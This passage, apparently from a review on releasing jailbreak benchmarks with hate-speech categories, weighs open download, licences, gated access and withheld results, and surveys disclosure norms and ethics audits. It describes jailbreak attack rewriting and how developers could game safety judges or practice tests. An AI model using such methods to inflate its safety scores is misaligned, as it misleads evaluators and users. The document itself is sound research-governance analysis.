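Publishing the judge creates a similar problem. A developer could place a copy of the judge between the model and the user and block every response that it flags. The model would then get a perfect safety score, even if the judge misses harmful responses, such as politely worded prejudice, and users still receive them. Ghosh and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping the details of AILuminate's judge confidential. Chao and colleagues publish theirs but forbid anyone who submits an attack or defence from using it, and they reserve the right to check entries by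 hand. That rule can stop researchers who submit results openly from tuning to the judge, but it doesn't bind a developer working in private.

### How long public tests last

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, used a system called BenchRisk to rate how well 26 benchmarks guard against 57 weaknesses that could mislead their users. Each weakness starts with a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1, and precautions reduce one or both. For example, a developer who can run a test without limit can gradually tune a model to it. BenchRisk gives this weakness a severity of 0.8. Restricting access reduces its likelihood by 70%, which lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the benchmark earns the difference, 0.56 points. The totals are then converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

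One of the five ratings covers longevity, or whether a test will stay informative over time. Twenty of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or less.

| Benchmark | Longevity score |
|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 |
| ARC-AGI-Private (a hidden set of reasoning puzzles) | 52 |
| ToxiGen | 10 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0 |

McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to academic norms, since conferences encourage researchers to publish data so that others can repeat the work. The scores reflect precautions, not measured lifetimes, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that a test is already useless. The team tried to compare longevity scores with how quickly models had improved on each benchmark, but only seven benchmarks were suitable, too few to draw a conclusion. Several members of the team also worked on AILuminate, which ranked first. The ranking is still plausible, because AILuminate has precautions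 that the others lack, but it shouldn't count as independent proof that those precautions work.

MLCommons also holds reserve prompts, which it can move into AILuminate's official set while watching for signs that models have been tuned to the old ones. Another approach is to generate new prompts regularly, as JBDistill, a system cited by Maple and colleagues, does to resist contamination. Renewal has drawbacks in the hate category, since someone has to check each new batch, and a model-written replacement may be easier or harder than the prompt it replaces. If so, a change in the score might be due to the test and not the model.

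Keeping a test hidden is also hard. Anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send the prompts to its developer's servers. Maple and colleagues limited their first release to open-weight models partly for this reason, and partly because the terms of some commercial services may forbid adversarial testing. This kept the prompts under their control, but the benchmark doesn't cover the closed models that many people use. Their seeds came from AILuminate's practice set. A tenth of that set is public, and the rest is available on request. A model trained on those seeds would do better on the plain requests, which would make its Resilience Gap look larger than it is.

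### The case for open records

The main objection to hidden tests is that outsiders cannot check them. Chao and colleagues created JailbreakBench in response to this problem. They found that many studies of attacks could not be reproduced because researchers had withheld their prompts, kept their code private or tested commercial models that later changed. Some public collections of prompts had also gone offline. The team therefore committed to publishing the attack prompts, responses and verdicts for every model and defence it evaluates. Maple and colleagues, who disagree with this policy, describe open release as a condition of submitting to JailbreakBench.

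Chao and colleagues also argue that open records will help defenders more than attackers, because the code for most attacks is already public and training on attack prompts is a promising way to make models more resistant. The first reason has the same weaknesses as any argument that material is already available. Their argument that open records let others check results is stronger, especially for hate speech. An outsider with the records can see whether a supposed success is a racist tract or a historical account that the judge misread, and a speaker of the language can notice that a translated insult makes no sense. With only a success rate, they would have to trust the people who ran the test.

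But outsiders can do much of this checking even if not every prompt is public. A representative sample would let them assess the wording and the labels, and approved reviewers could examine the rest, as MLCommons proposes for the material it withholds. The objection to secrecy is stronger when developers grade their own models on undisclosed data, because they have more to gain from a flattering score than an independent organisation does. The SafetyPrompts review found this practice in 11 of the 16 developers' reports it examined.

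McGregor and colleagues argue that how open a benchmark should be depends on its purpose. Researchers who want to improve models need to see individual prompts and failures, and they can accept that the test will become less informative over time. People deciding whether a model is safe enough to use need a score that developers have not trained for. A single set of hate prompts can't serve both purposes for long, but two matched sets, one published and one hidden, can if the organisation holding the hidden set can afford to maintain it.

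## Forms of release, from open download to withheld prompts

A team can release part of a jailbreak dataset by splitting the test into a public set and a hidden set, or by publishing a sample. It can also ask users to accept conditions, approve each user individually, or keep the prompts and run the test itself. Under stricter forms of release, fewer people hold the text, and everyone else has to rely more on whoever controls it.

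### Open download

Anyone can download an openly released file without giving a name or a reason. MLCommons released 1,200 AILuminate prompts this way, a tenth of the practice set. The licence, CC BY 4.0, lets people adapt and republish the text as long as they credit the source. If the sample is split equally between the 12 hazard categories, as the full set is, about 100 of its prompts concern hate.

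Open files are easy to build into other tools. PyRIT, Microsoft's software for testing AI systems, has a function that loads the sample and labels each prompt with its hazard category. An engineer can then include or exclude the hate prompts in a test with a few lines of code. Open release also gives a student or a small charity the same access as a large laboratory.

Open download does nothing to prevent misuse. The publisher doesn't know who has the file, so it can't tell users about a faulty prompt or ask them to delete one. MLCommons discourages developers from training on its sample, because of contamination, but the CC BY license doesn't forbid it. This lack of control is usually tolerable for seed prompts on hate, which add little risk, but harder to accept for a file of fully written abuse.

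### Use licences

A licence can restrict how people use a dataset, whether or not it restricts who can get it. The *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025) gives the terms for SORRY-Bench, a refusal test of 440 requests. Users may test and study models, including for commercial purposes. They may not share the dataset, train a model for a harmful purpose, generate illegal content, or give the prompts to models that produce images, audio or video. The owners can require a user to delete every copy and confirm this in writing, and can end the agreement at any time without giving a reason.

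Young and Moody (2026) set different limits on the use of the 1,554 prompts in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, which ask for malicious software. They allow people to use the prompts to measure refusals, train models to refuse, and study how refusal works inside a model. They exclude training a model to produce more malicious code, whatever the reason, carrying out attacks, and evading the filters of deployed systems.

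The difference would matter for a hate category. Suppose a team wants to train a model to write racist prompts for testing other models. Under the SORRY-Bench terms, the team could argue that its purpose is not harmful. A rule like Young and Moody's would exclude the project if the trained model wrote more hateful text. Such a rule is easier to apply because an outsider can test a model's behavior but not its makers' intentions, though it would also block some legitimate research.

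People who intend harm can ignore either kind of rule. To enforce a licence, the owners have to discover the breach, identify the person and be willing to go to court, which few research teams can afford. The SORRY-Bench terms provide for written confirmation of deletion but not for inspection. Licences have more effect on companies and universities, which have lawyers and want to protect their reputations. They also restrict honest users. Because the SORRY-Bench terms ban passing the dataset on, a researcher can't attach its prompts to a paper so that readers can repeat the experiment.

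A licence is weaker still when people can get the same text elsewhere. All of Young and Moody's prompts came from four published benchmarks. Two had the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The other two had no explicit licence, so Young and Moody rely on fair use for research and promise to remove an original author's prompts within 30 days of a request. Anyone who dislikes their conditions can get the prompts from the four benchmarks, but would have to repeat the selection and labelling.

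### Gated access

Gated datasets require people to complete a step before downloading the files. On Hugging Face, a dataset's owner can admit everyone who logs in, shares contact details and accepts the conditions, or review each request by hand. Users of SORRY-Bench must click to accept its licence. Young and Moody plan to give "bona fide researchers" the text of their prompts on request, while publishing their code and labels openly. They also promised the maintainers of the four source benchmarks 14 days' notice before opening access to anyone.

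Even an access gate that admits everyone keeps the text out of search results and away from programs that collect web pages for training data. It also keeps visitors to the dataset's page from seeing hateful rows. It does less to stop people from deliberately training on the test data. The SORRY-Bench licence bans training for harmful purposes but does not clearly rule out training a model to refuse the benchmark's 440 requests, which would spoil the test.

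In the formula for added risk, a gate reduces the number of misusers a release reaches. It doesn't change how much a copy helps those who get one, and a single leak can undo its effect. Suppose each recipient has a 0.5% chance of posting the file publicly, by carelessness or on purpose. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 14% with 30 recipients and 78% with 300. The SORRY-Bench page showed 1,129 downloads in one month. Some people may have downloaded it more than once, but a gate that lets so many people through is more likely to delay public copies than to prevent them.

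A dataset's owner can make leaks easier to find by putting a unique string of characters in each copy. Searching for the string may then turn up a copy on another site and show who originally received it. However, someone who wants to hide the source can delete the string. The owner can ask the site to remove a leaked copy, but this doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded from there.

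Versioning a dataset helps when its users are honest. The SORRY-Bench release of March 2025 dropped a category on impersonation because its definition was ambiguous and most models complied with its requests. The date in the release's name lets researchers state which version they used, so readers don't mistake a change in the test for a change in the models. An owner who has kept users' contact details can also tell them to stop using an old version. However, old copies still work, and they still contain any hate prompt the owner later removed for naming a real person.

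### Approval by hand

Reviewing each request can exclude people whom a click-through gate would admit, but a reviewer has to judge who is a genuine researcher. A university e-mail address is easier to check than an applicant's purpose, so a busy reviewer will tend to rely on the address. This favours a student at a well-known university over a moderator at a small charity or an independent researcher from a targeted group, even if the student has no better reason to see the data. A university address is also weak evidence of how the applicant will use the prompts.

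Teams can reduce this bias by asking every applicant for a short plan and a referee, and by publishing their criteria and how many requests they accept and refuse. This takes time, which may be why small teams limit access to "researchers" without listing specific conditions.

Gated access also creates records of the people who apply. An application to download antisemitic or anti-Muslim prompts can look damning out of context, and a list of such applications could leak or end up in a court case. Someone who studies hatred of a minority in a country whose government persecutes it has good reason not to apply under their own name. A team should therefore collect only what it needs for the decision and delete unsuccessful applications soon afterwards. But to trace leaks, the team must keep a record of who received each copy. That record is probably not worth the risk to applicants for seed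 prompts, but it may be for attack prompts that still work.

In the most informal arrangement, a researcher describes in general terms how the successful prompts were framed, withholds their exact wording, and offers it to other researchers on request. This requires no setup and keeps effective prompts out of public files, but it makes access depend on one person, who may change jobs, lose interest or receive more requests than they can answer.

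Medical research gives some idea of how promises to share data turn out. Many medical researchers who said they were willing to share their data did not supply it when others asked. Biomedical data often concern patients, so those researchers had reasons for caution that don't apply to invented prompts. But researchers who write jailbreak prompts have to consider misuse, and may find it simpler not to answer requests. Nobody appears to have checked how often researchers keep such promises for jailbreak datasets.

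A paper that offers its prompts on request should not get full credit for being reproducible. The offer is more reliable if a department or library handles requests from a shared address, promises a reply within a fixed time and keeps its own copy of the data. Young and Moody promise to acknowledge removal requests within five working days when they come from people who wrote the source prompts. People who request access need a similar promise just as much.

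### Public samples and tests run by their owner

AILuminate combines several forms of release. The table is based on MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a guide to the benchmark's four tests as they stood in December 2024.

| Test | Prompts | Terms for the prompts | Judge | May users publish results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | CC BY 4.0 | Open source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | AILuminate licence | Open source | No |
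| Online practice | 12,000 | AILuminate licence | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Confidential | Private | Yes |

The 1,200 demo prompts form the public sample. MLCommons supplies the rest of the practice set on request, but its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls all 12,000 practice prompts "public". Readers of a paper that uses a "public" set should check whether they can download it or have to request it.

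Publishing a sample of the prompts lets outsiders judge the wording, see what the test counts as hate and notice which groups it leaves out. But a sample is a poor basis for measurement. If about 100 hate prompts covered seven groups equally, each group would have about 14, and one changed verdict would move a model's score for that group by about seven percentage points. A sample also gives developers something to train on, and if it comes from the same pool as the hidden prompts, it shows them what the hidden prompts look like.

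In the official test, MLCommons runs the hidden prompts itself and evaluates the responses with its private judge. The developer receives scores and the public sees published grades, so this arrangement gives no prompts to people who would misuse them. Developers can prepare with the online practice test. According to a later edition of MLCommons' *Technical Users*, the practice test uses about half of the benchmark's full prompt set, chosen at random, and closely approximates the official result.

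Feedback of this kind can weaken a hidden test. A developer could submit 20 slightly different versions of a model and release the one with the best practice score without seeing a prompt. That version's lead would be partly luck, and might also come partly from habits that the judge scores highly. An organisation that runs a test on its own servers therefore has to limit how often developers can submit models, or report scores too coarsely to guide small adjustments.

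An organization that controls a test can also restrict what people report about it. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing results from the demo or practice sets. The rule stops a developer from tuning a model on the practice prompts and then advertising the score. But it also bars an independent researcher from reporting that a model readily insulted one minority in response to the demo prompts, a finding of public interest. The guidelines are also hard to reconcile with CC BY, which puts no condition on publishing results. A lawyer might conclude that the researcher can publish, though a cautious university might still advise against it.

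MLCommons' standing as an independent grader depends partly on how it treats the developers it tests. Under its announced policy for AILuminate, MLCommons gives developers notice and a practice test while trying to keep up with new models. Notice lets a developer correct errors in how the test was set up, but it also gives the developer time to adapt its system to the test.

### Results backed by audited evidence

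In the strictest form of publication, a team releases its results and a description of its method, withholds the prompts and outputs from the public, and lets selected auditors examine them. MLCommons released its 2026 jailbreak benchmark this way, and Maple and colleagues explain the procedure in unusual detail.

| Part of the benchmark | Published | Kept for authorised review |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | A classification of attack types, with results per type averaged over all models | The specific attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code, and which attack went with which seed prompt |
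| Judge | The stages of judging, the scoring rules and the error rates | The models it consists of, their instructions, and the thresholds and rules for combining their verdicts |
| Results per model | An overall grade and Resilience Gap | Results by hazard and by attack type |
| Results per hazard | Averages over all eight models | Results for each model |
| Records | None in full | Prompts, responses, human labels and scores |

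Maple and colleagues want to keep usable material from attackers and to stop developers from tuning their models to the test. Misuse is the stronger reason for withholding attacks, which may work for any hazard, while tuning is the stronger one for withholding the judge's components. They add that nobody can centrally repair an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so an attack that works on one may keep working.

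The seed prompts are a partial exception, because part of the practice set they came from is already open. Future releases are meant to use the official set instead. Until then, MLCommons will still keep the rewritten prompts private.

Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the withheld evidence under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues list confidential appendices, secure storage, third-party checks and time-stamped submissions as ways to arrange this access. A time stamp lets a researcher prove later that they found a weakness first, which removes one incentive to publish an attack early. Developers should not be able to settle a dispute by vouching for their own results. So far, one member organisation of MLCommons has reviewed how the attacks were implemented. This is a real check, but a consortium member is less independent than an outside auditor.

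An error in the benchmark illustrates why access matters. Maple and colleagues had intended to exclude any model that helped to create the attacks, since it might be unusually vulnerable to them. After running the tests, they discovered that one attack had used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, which was also among the eight models under test. They disclosed the overlap, estimated its effect and found that the model's grade would not change. Readers could not have found the error because the identity of the attacks is secret, but an auditor with the full records could have.

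The team treated every disclosure decision as irreversible, because nobody can take back a published result. It therefore assessed each item by its worst realistic harm, not its typical one, using the six hazard questions, which include severity and scale. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages over all models. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish results for each model later, because specialists advised that these would help organisations working against such abuse.

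Judging a release by its worst realistic harm is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic and permanent, but it gives less guidance on hate speech. The worst realistic outcome of a hateful text is that it contributes to violence, which could be a reason to withhold almost any example, including many in history books. A team still has to ask how likely that outcome is and how much the release would increase that likelihood. Withholding also has drawbacks. For example, a school choosing between the eight models can't learn from the benchmark which of them most readily writes racist abuse.

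Accuracy is the barrier to publishing that comparison for hate. A member organisation suggested publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error, and MLCommons adopted this condition for results that show how a particular model performs on a particular hazard. The benchmark can't yet meet the condition because its judge gives a verdict on each response without a measure of confidence, and makes more errors than the team considers acceptable. Any margin of error would therefore account for chance in the choice of prompts but not for the judge's mistakes.

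Sampling error alone is large, because each model received only 24 plain hate requests. If a model's true rate of unsafe answers were the category average of 17.71%, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. Chance could easily produce the 17-point difference between a model that failed on two prompts and one that failed on six. Rewriting the same 24 requests with several attacks yields more responses but doesn't add new kinds of hate. A published ranking would have harmed some developers and made others look better than they were, largely by chance.

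The condition is sound, but MLCommons applies it unevenly, since the same judge produced the overall grade and Resilience Gap it published for each model. Those figures are based on 264 seed prompts, so sampling error matters less. MLCommons also grades each model relative to a reference system, which should cancel errors that affect all models equally. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this does not cancel errors that depend on a model's style of answering.

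MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice before publication. They could decline to be named only if a model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none of the eight did. MLCommons also circulated preliminary results and its disclosure plan to working group members and outside experts. It intends to review the approach for the next version, when a better judge and more prompts may allow it to publish results for each model and hazard.

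Few university teams could copy this procedure in full, because it needs secure storage, staff to deal with auditors and an organisation that will still exist in several years. A small team can adopt parts of it, such as publishing its judge's error rates and leaving a complete copy of the evidence with a university library.

### Two release plans for one dataset

The following dataset is invented. A team wrote 500 seed prompts requesting hateful text, 50 about each of ten groups. It rewrote each prompt in ten ways to make 5,000 attack prompts, then sent all 5,500 prompts to four models and stored the 22,000 outputs. Its judge is a set of instructions for an existing language model, which labelled 6,000 of the outputs hateful.

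The seed prompts need little protection. The team can publish 400 and hold back 100 (ten for each group) to check later for contamination. They should show a masked sample on the dataset's page, label every row in the file as a test prompt, and record who or what wrote it.

The outputs need much stricter handling. In the hate category, the text itself is the harm, and under the MLCommons standard a complete, reusable piece of hateful rhetoric can count as actionable even if it contains no instructions. The team should therefore keep the 6,000 hateful texts out of public files. It can instead publish a table listing the prompt number, model and judge's verdict for every output, which is enough to calculate all the success rates.

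Publishing the 16,000 outputs labelled harmless could still release hate speech. If the judge missed 5% of the hateful texts and never labelled a harmless text hateful, the file would contain about 300 of them. A better way to let others check the judge is to give approved reviewers a random sample of 300 outputs. If they agreed with the judge on 90% of these, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

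The team can publish the judge with its error rates for each group, since doing so adds little risk unless the team also releases a large file of working attacks.

That leaves the 5,000 attack prompts, on which reasonable teams could disagree.

| Layer | More open plan | More restricted plan |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 400 open, 100 held back | The same |
| Attack prompts | Download after approval, under a licence | Kept by the team, which runs them on request |
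| Outputs | Verdicts open, 300 texts for approved reviewers | The same |
| Judge | Open, with error rates | The same |

The more open plan is reasonable if the attack prompts give misusers little beyond what public attacks already offer. A leak would then do limited damage, and researchers who build defences would benefit from having the exact wording. But a leak could be serious if the prompts work noticeably better than public ones, or if they also work for requests about weapons or other crimes. Under the more restricted plan, which is meant for that case, researchers would have to send their models to the team or wait for it to run the test.

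The team can test this assumption before choosing a plan by comparing its attacks with ones that are already easy to find. It can run both on current models, using hate prompts and a few requests from more dangerous categories, and delete the answers to the more dangerous requests. If the public attacks succeed 30% of the time and the new ones succeed 32% of the time in every category, the more open plan is reasonable. If the new ones succeed 55% of the time, the team should choose the restricted plan. It should also look at its ten rewriting methods separately, since it may be able to release eight and withhold two.

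If the team can't run the comparison, it should begin with the restricted plan, because it can open the file later but can't recall it once it's public. It should also set a date, perhaps a year ahead, for a named person to repeat the test and decide again. Without a date, a file meant to be withheld for a year could stay closed because nobody remembered to review the decision.

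## What codes and reviewers require, and what researchers do

Most of the precautions described so far are voluntary. Conferences and professional bodies have ethics rules, but these mainly require researchers to explain their decisions and rarely specify what a team may publish.

### What the official texts require

The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for language research, has adopted the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery. Kaffee and colleagues quote its provision that professionals should consider whether the results of their work "will be used in socially responsible ways". Researchers who create a hate dataset therefore have to think about misuse, but the provision contains no test for deciding whether to release it.

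Authors who submit papers to the association's conferences also complete the *Responsible NLP Research Checklist* (2023). For each question, they either point to the relevant section of the paper or justify answering "no". One question is whether they discussed potential risks. A "no" is not grounds for rejection.

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for these conferences, advises authors to consider harm from correct use, mistaken results and misuse. It uses the term "dual use" for all three, which is much broader than deliberate harmful reuse. It also advises authors to consider citing work on measures such as gated release, monitoring for misuse, and publishing defences alongside attacks, but they can follow this advice without adopting any of the measures.

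The Responsible NLP Research checklist draws largely on one that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced in 2021, according to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. The NeurIPS checklist now includes a question on whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. The guidance recommends safeguards such as usage rules or access restrictions, and authors are expected to make a good-faith effort. It does not define "high risk", so one team could describe access restrictions for its hate prompts while another answered that the question did not apply.

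USENIX, an association that runs one of the leading computer security conferences, set stricter rules for 2026. Every paper had to include an ethics appendix of up to one page that analysed how the research could affect people and organisations, or gave a justified alternative to that analysis. Authors also had to attest that they believed their research and their plans after publication were ethical. *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2*, a university lecture by Li (2026), reproduces the guidelines, which cover the effects of publication "now and in the future" and count the research team and society at large among those affected. The analysis for a hate speech dataset would therefore have to cover targeted groups and annotators as well as developers.

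USENIX's 2025 guidelines encouraged authors to consider everyone affected by their research but did not require it. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) offers worked examples for teams that have never done such an analysis.

The same conference expected authors to share their data and code when they submitted a paper. Refusing leads to immediate rejection, according to secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy*, a page for security researchers who release such materials. But the call for papers allowed authors to withhold materials if they explained why. Its examples of reasons were licensing restrictions, attacks that could be misused before defences are in place, and harm to the people studied. None of these quite fits a file of hateful outputs, which remains harmful after developers improve their defences and demeans people who never took part in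 the study. A team that wanted to withhold the file would have to justify this with its own analysis of who could be hurt.

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published, adapted the ethics of medical research to computing. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, explain its four principles:

- respect for persons, which includes informed consent and the protection of vulnerable people
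- beneficence, which includes weighing harms against benefits
- justice, which includes fairness in who bears the burdens of research
- respect for law and the public interest

Authors have to follow the report only if their conference adopts it. Several security conferences refer to it, although the department has archived it without publishing a replacement.

| Text | What authors have to do | What is left to them | What can happen to the paper |
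|---|---|---|---|
| *Responsible NLP Research Checklist* | Answer the questions and justify each "no" | Whether to restrict access or provide defences | Rejection for misleading answers, but not for a "no" |
| NeurIPS checklist | Complete the checklist | Whether the release is high-risk and which safeguards to use | Rejection if the checklist is missing; reviewers may accept a justified "no" |
| USENIX rules for 2026 | Analyse who is affected, and share materials or explain why not | Which form of release to choose | Rejection without review if the ethics appendix is missing or inadequate |
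| Menlo Report | Nothing, unless a conference adopts it | How to apply the principles | Nothing directly |

### What reviewers can enforce

Reviewers can easily check that a paper has an ethics section, but it is much harder for them to check whether the section's claims are true, such as whether a team reviews access requests or has deleted its outputs.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. All six reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, but only two, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, required an ethics section in every paper. Two conferences had rules on dual use, which applied only in some circumstances. Two others dealt with ethics in one or two sentences, which gives authors little idea of what counts as adequate.

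Language conferences rely more on openness. Since 2025, they have published the completed checklist with each accepted paper, a policy that began with ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Readers can see whether a team left the question on risks blank. Reviewers can also flag a paper for a separate ethics review, although ACL acknowledges that it has far too few people to do all the reviewing it would like.

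Timing also weakens enforcement. Authors often post a paper and its dataset online before reviewers see them. By the time a reviewer objects to a file of racist outputs, people may have copied it, and rejecting the paper won't remove those copies. Reviewing projects at the planning stage could prevent this. Kaffee and colleagues describe an earlier trial of an ethics and society review board, which examined research proposals for harm to society and influenced the resulting projects.

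It is also unclear how well the existing procedures work. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of security and privacy conferences, reports little empirical evidence on these procedures and finds that conferences have not clearly stated what the procedures are meant to achieve.

### Why coordinated disclosure fits a hate dataset poorly

Researchers who find a security flaw in a program usually tell its maker before publishing, to allow time for a repair, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, recommend giving 60 to 90 days' notice and saying so in the paper. If there is no maker to contact, researchers can go to a computer emergency response team, which handles security problems, or to another trusted group.

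The procedure can work for language models. Lent and colleagues describe a team that found a way to extract part of a commercial model, reported it to OpenAI, and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk. That case involved a specific weakness and a company that controlled the affected system, but a hate dataset often involves neither.

Hate prompts may work on dozens of models, including ones the researchers never tested. Lent and colleagues point out that researchers can easily expand an experiment to more models and languages, but disclosure depends on personal contact with each developer. A university team that tests 40 models might have to contact 20 companies, some of which will not reply.

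A model is also harder to repair than an ordinary program. A developer may have to retrain the model at great expense, and the problem may come from the training data. When researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large collection of images and captions, its owners took the collection offline. Developers who had already trained models on it still had to choose between retraining them and accepting the risk, but disclosure at least let them make that choice knowingly.

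If anyone can download a model, its developer can release a safer version but can't recall existing copies. Lent and colleagues still recommend trying to warn the developer, for instance through the page that hosts the model. Users who hear about the problem can then switch to another model.

Developers may also disagree about whether anything needs repair. Financial Cryptography and Data Security's *Ethics and Etiquette* lists software flaws and hardware design weaknesses as examples of what researchers should disclose. Engineers can usually agree on whether such a flaw exists, but an output that violates one company's hate speech policy may be acceptable under another's. Blocking a published attack prompt also doesn't remove a model's wider tendency to write abuse. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, requests for hate speech made without a jailbreak produced unsafe answers almost as often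 as jailbreak attacks did.

Waiting 90 days does not make stored outputs safer. Coordinated disclosure also takes place between researchers and developers, so it doesn't warn targeted groups or give them a say.

Disclosure is most useful for new attack prompts that work on a commercial model, especially if they also work for requests about weapons. The JailbreakBench team shared its attacks with companies before publication, while the HackAPrompt organisers gave companies no early access. MLCommons gave 14 days' notice, well short of what Lent and colleagues recommend, but it was publishing grades, not the attacks. For seed prompts, a table showing which groups a model fails to protect may help its developer more than a formal vulnerability report.

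USENIX allows authors to contact affected companies during anonymous review, so they don't have to wait for the conference's decision. Early contact also avoids a dilemma that Lent and colleagues take from earlier work on security ethics. In it, a reviewer who works for an affected company learns of a serious flaw from a confidential manuscript, and has to choose between protecting the company's users and keeping the manuscript confidential.

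### What surveys and audits show

Kaffee and colleagues surveyed language researchers about misuse, as did van Miltenburg (2025) in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*. Three audits examined what researchers wrote in their papers.

| Study | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kaffee and colleagues | 48 complete responses, 2022 | 31.8% took no steps against misuse |
| van Miltenburg | 23 language-generation researchers, 2024 | A list of concerns and remedies, without counts for most answers |
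| Lent and colleagues | 80 papers on attacks and defences for language technology, 2019–2024 | 41 did not discuss ethics; none reported coordinated disclosure |
| Sri Ramulu and colleagues | 1,154 papers from four security conferences, 2024, and 24 interviews | 839 papers did not discuss ethics |
| Happe and Cito | 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems, 2023–2026 | 57% recognised dual use; 15% reported a concrete countermeasure |

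Kaffee and colleagues advertised their survey on Twitter, Reddit and mailing lists. Most of the 256 participants gave only partial responses, which the team discarded. Among the rest, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The most common precaution, at 22.7%, was choosing tasks that seemed hard to misuse, which a team building a hate dataset can't rely on. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support.

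No whole number of people out of 48 gives 31.8%, so some respondents probably skipped the question (14 of 44 would give that percentage). Only four respondents were based outside Europe and North America, and the survey ended in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. People interested in the topic of misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the share of all researchers who take no steps may be higher than among respondents.

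Van Miltenburg's survey went to a mailing list of 400 to 500 people, and only about 5% replied. It did not record whether they worked in universities or companies. The answers are useful mainly for showing the range of opinion. Seven people thought that some research topics were off limits, and their examples included generating malicious content. Another respondent called the question about negative effects ridiculous, since people can misuse a hammer or a kitchen sink. Van Miltenburg replied that academics are paid to acquire and share knowledge, so they should consider what others may do with it.

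Lent and colleagues found their 80 papers by searching a large archive of peer-reviewed language research for "security" and terms for particular kinds of attack. They did not search specifically for jailbreaks, and they left out preprints, where many new attacks first appear. They suspect that practice is worse in preprints but did not test this.

Their finding on disclosure may undercount warnings to companies, because they searched the papers for reports of disclosure and counted a team that didn't mention a warning as not having given one. Many of the papers also attacked older models or ones the researchers had trained themselves, so there was little reason to warn anyone, or nobody to warn. It is still striking that no paper reported a disclosure, because some tested newer commercial models.

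Of the 1,154 security papers, 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics. Most of these presented proofs, system designs or ways to detect flaws, and did not report specific vulnerabilities or experiments on people. Conferences did not require ethics discussions in 2024, so leaving one out was not necessarily a breach of duty. Of the 116 papers involving human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with about a fifth of the rest. A jailbreak dataset can easily be treated as work without human subjects, because researchers may regard the model as the only thing they are testing. Only 11 of all the papers explicitly mentioned protecting vulnerable people.

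Sri Ramulu and colleagues left out workshops and specialist conferences. They also could not count projects that researchers abandoned for ethical reasons. Any audit of published papers misses such projects, so it underestimates how much restraint researchers show.

The closest comparison with jailbreaking comes from Happe and Cito's review of 54 papers. In nine of them, researchers deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's developer. Three papers did describe contacting developers about dangerous capabilities, so the researchers knew that this was possible. Happe and Cito suggest that the researchers saw bypassing the safeguards as a by-product of their work, not worth reporting.

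They also found that researchers often discuss misuse without doing much about it. Of the papers, 91% described precautions to protect the experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated environment, but few helped outsiders defend themselves. Among papers that released code or prompts, 70% mentioned dual use, compared with 44% of those that released neither.

The 15% figure is probably too low, because it excludes teams that withheld their code without giving a reason. If all those teams withheld it for safety, and general advice to defenders also counts, the figure rises to 70%. Happe and Cito excluded benchmarks, the category most jailbreak datasets belong to.

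None of the five studies examined jailbreak datasets with a hate category, so they don't show how often teams that publish such datasets withhold outputs or warn developers. A researcher could audit this without much difficulty by checking the form of release, the ethics statement and any report of disclosure for each of the 13 jailbreak datasets in the SafetyPrompts review.

### Four common justifications

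Apart from the claim that the material is already public, ethics statements tend to cite defensive intent, raising awareness, a research-only label, or compliance with a policy to justify publication. Each can be a good reason, but authors often give it without evidence.

In *Behind the Mask*, Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2025) present a benchmark of 500 prompts on engineering hazards. The benchmark has no hate category, but the paper's ethics statement is typical. In it, they acknowledge that others could misuse their work and explain that they made the dataset for defensive research, "not to facilitate offensive capabilities". They describe the data and models as "strictly for research and evaluation purposes" and ask anyone who applies the work to follow ethical and regulatory guidelines.

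**Defensive intent** is relevant to whether authors are to blame for misuse, but does not change what a misuser can do with the file. Lent and colleagues found that some authors considered their work risk-free because it presented a defence, while others warned that attackers could study a defence to get around it. A team could support a claim that its dataset helps defenders by training a filter on part of the dataset and showing that it catches more hateful text in the rest. It should also explain why defenders need the exact prompts, since a developer may need only the results for each group. Zheng and colleagues hope their dataset will help others build safeguards, but they give no such evidence in their ethics statement.

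**Raising awareness** is a common reason for publishing attacks, according to Lent and colleagues. This reason is strongest when developers or users don't know about a weakness. Most developers already know that their models can write racist abuse, so a team should identify what its work adds, such as evidence of a high failure rate for one minority or language. Even then, the team can raise awareness by reporting its results without publishing thousands of outputs. Lent and colleagues argue that defenders also need working code, because attackers have more time than defenders do to recreate a published method. That argument supports giving defenders access to attack prompts, but hardly justifies publishing the abuse those prompts produced.

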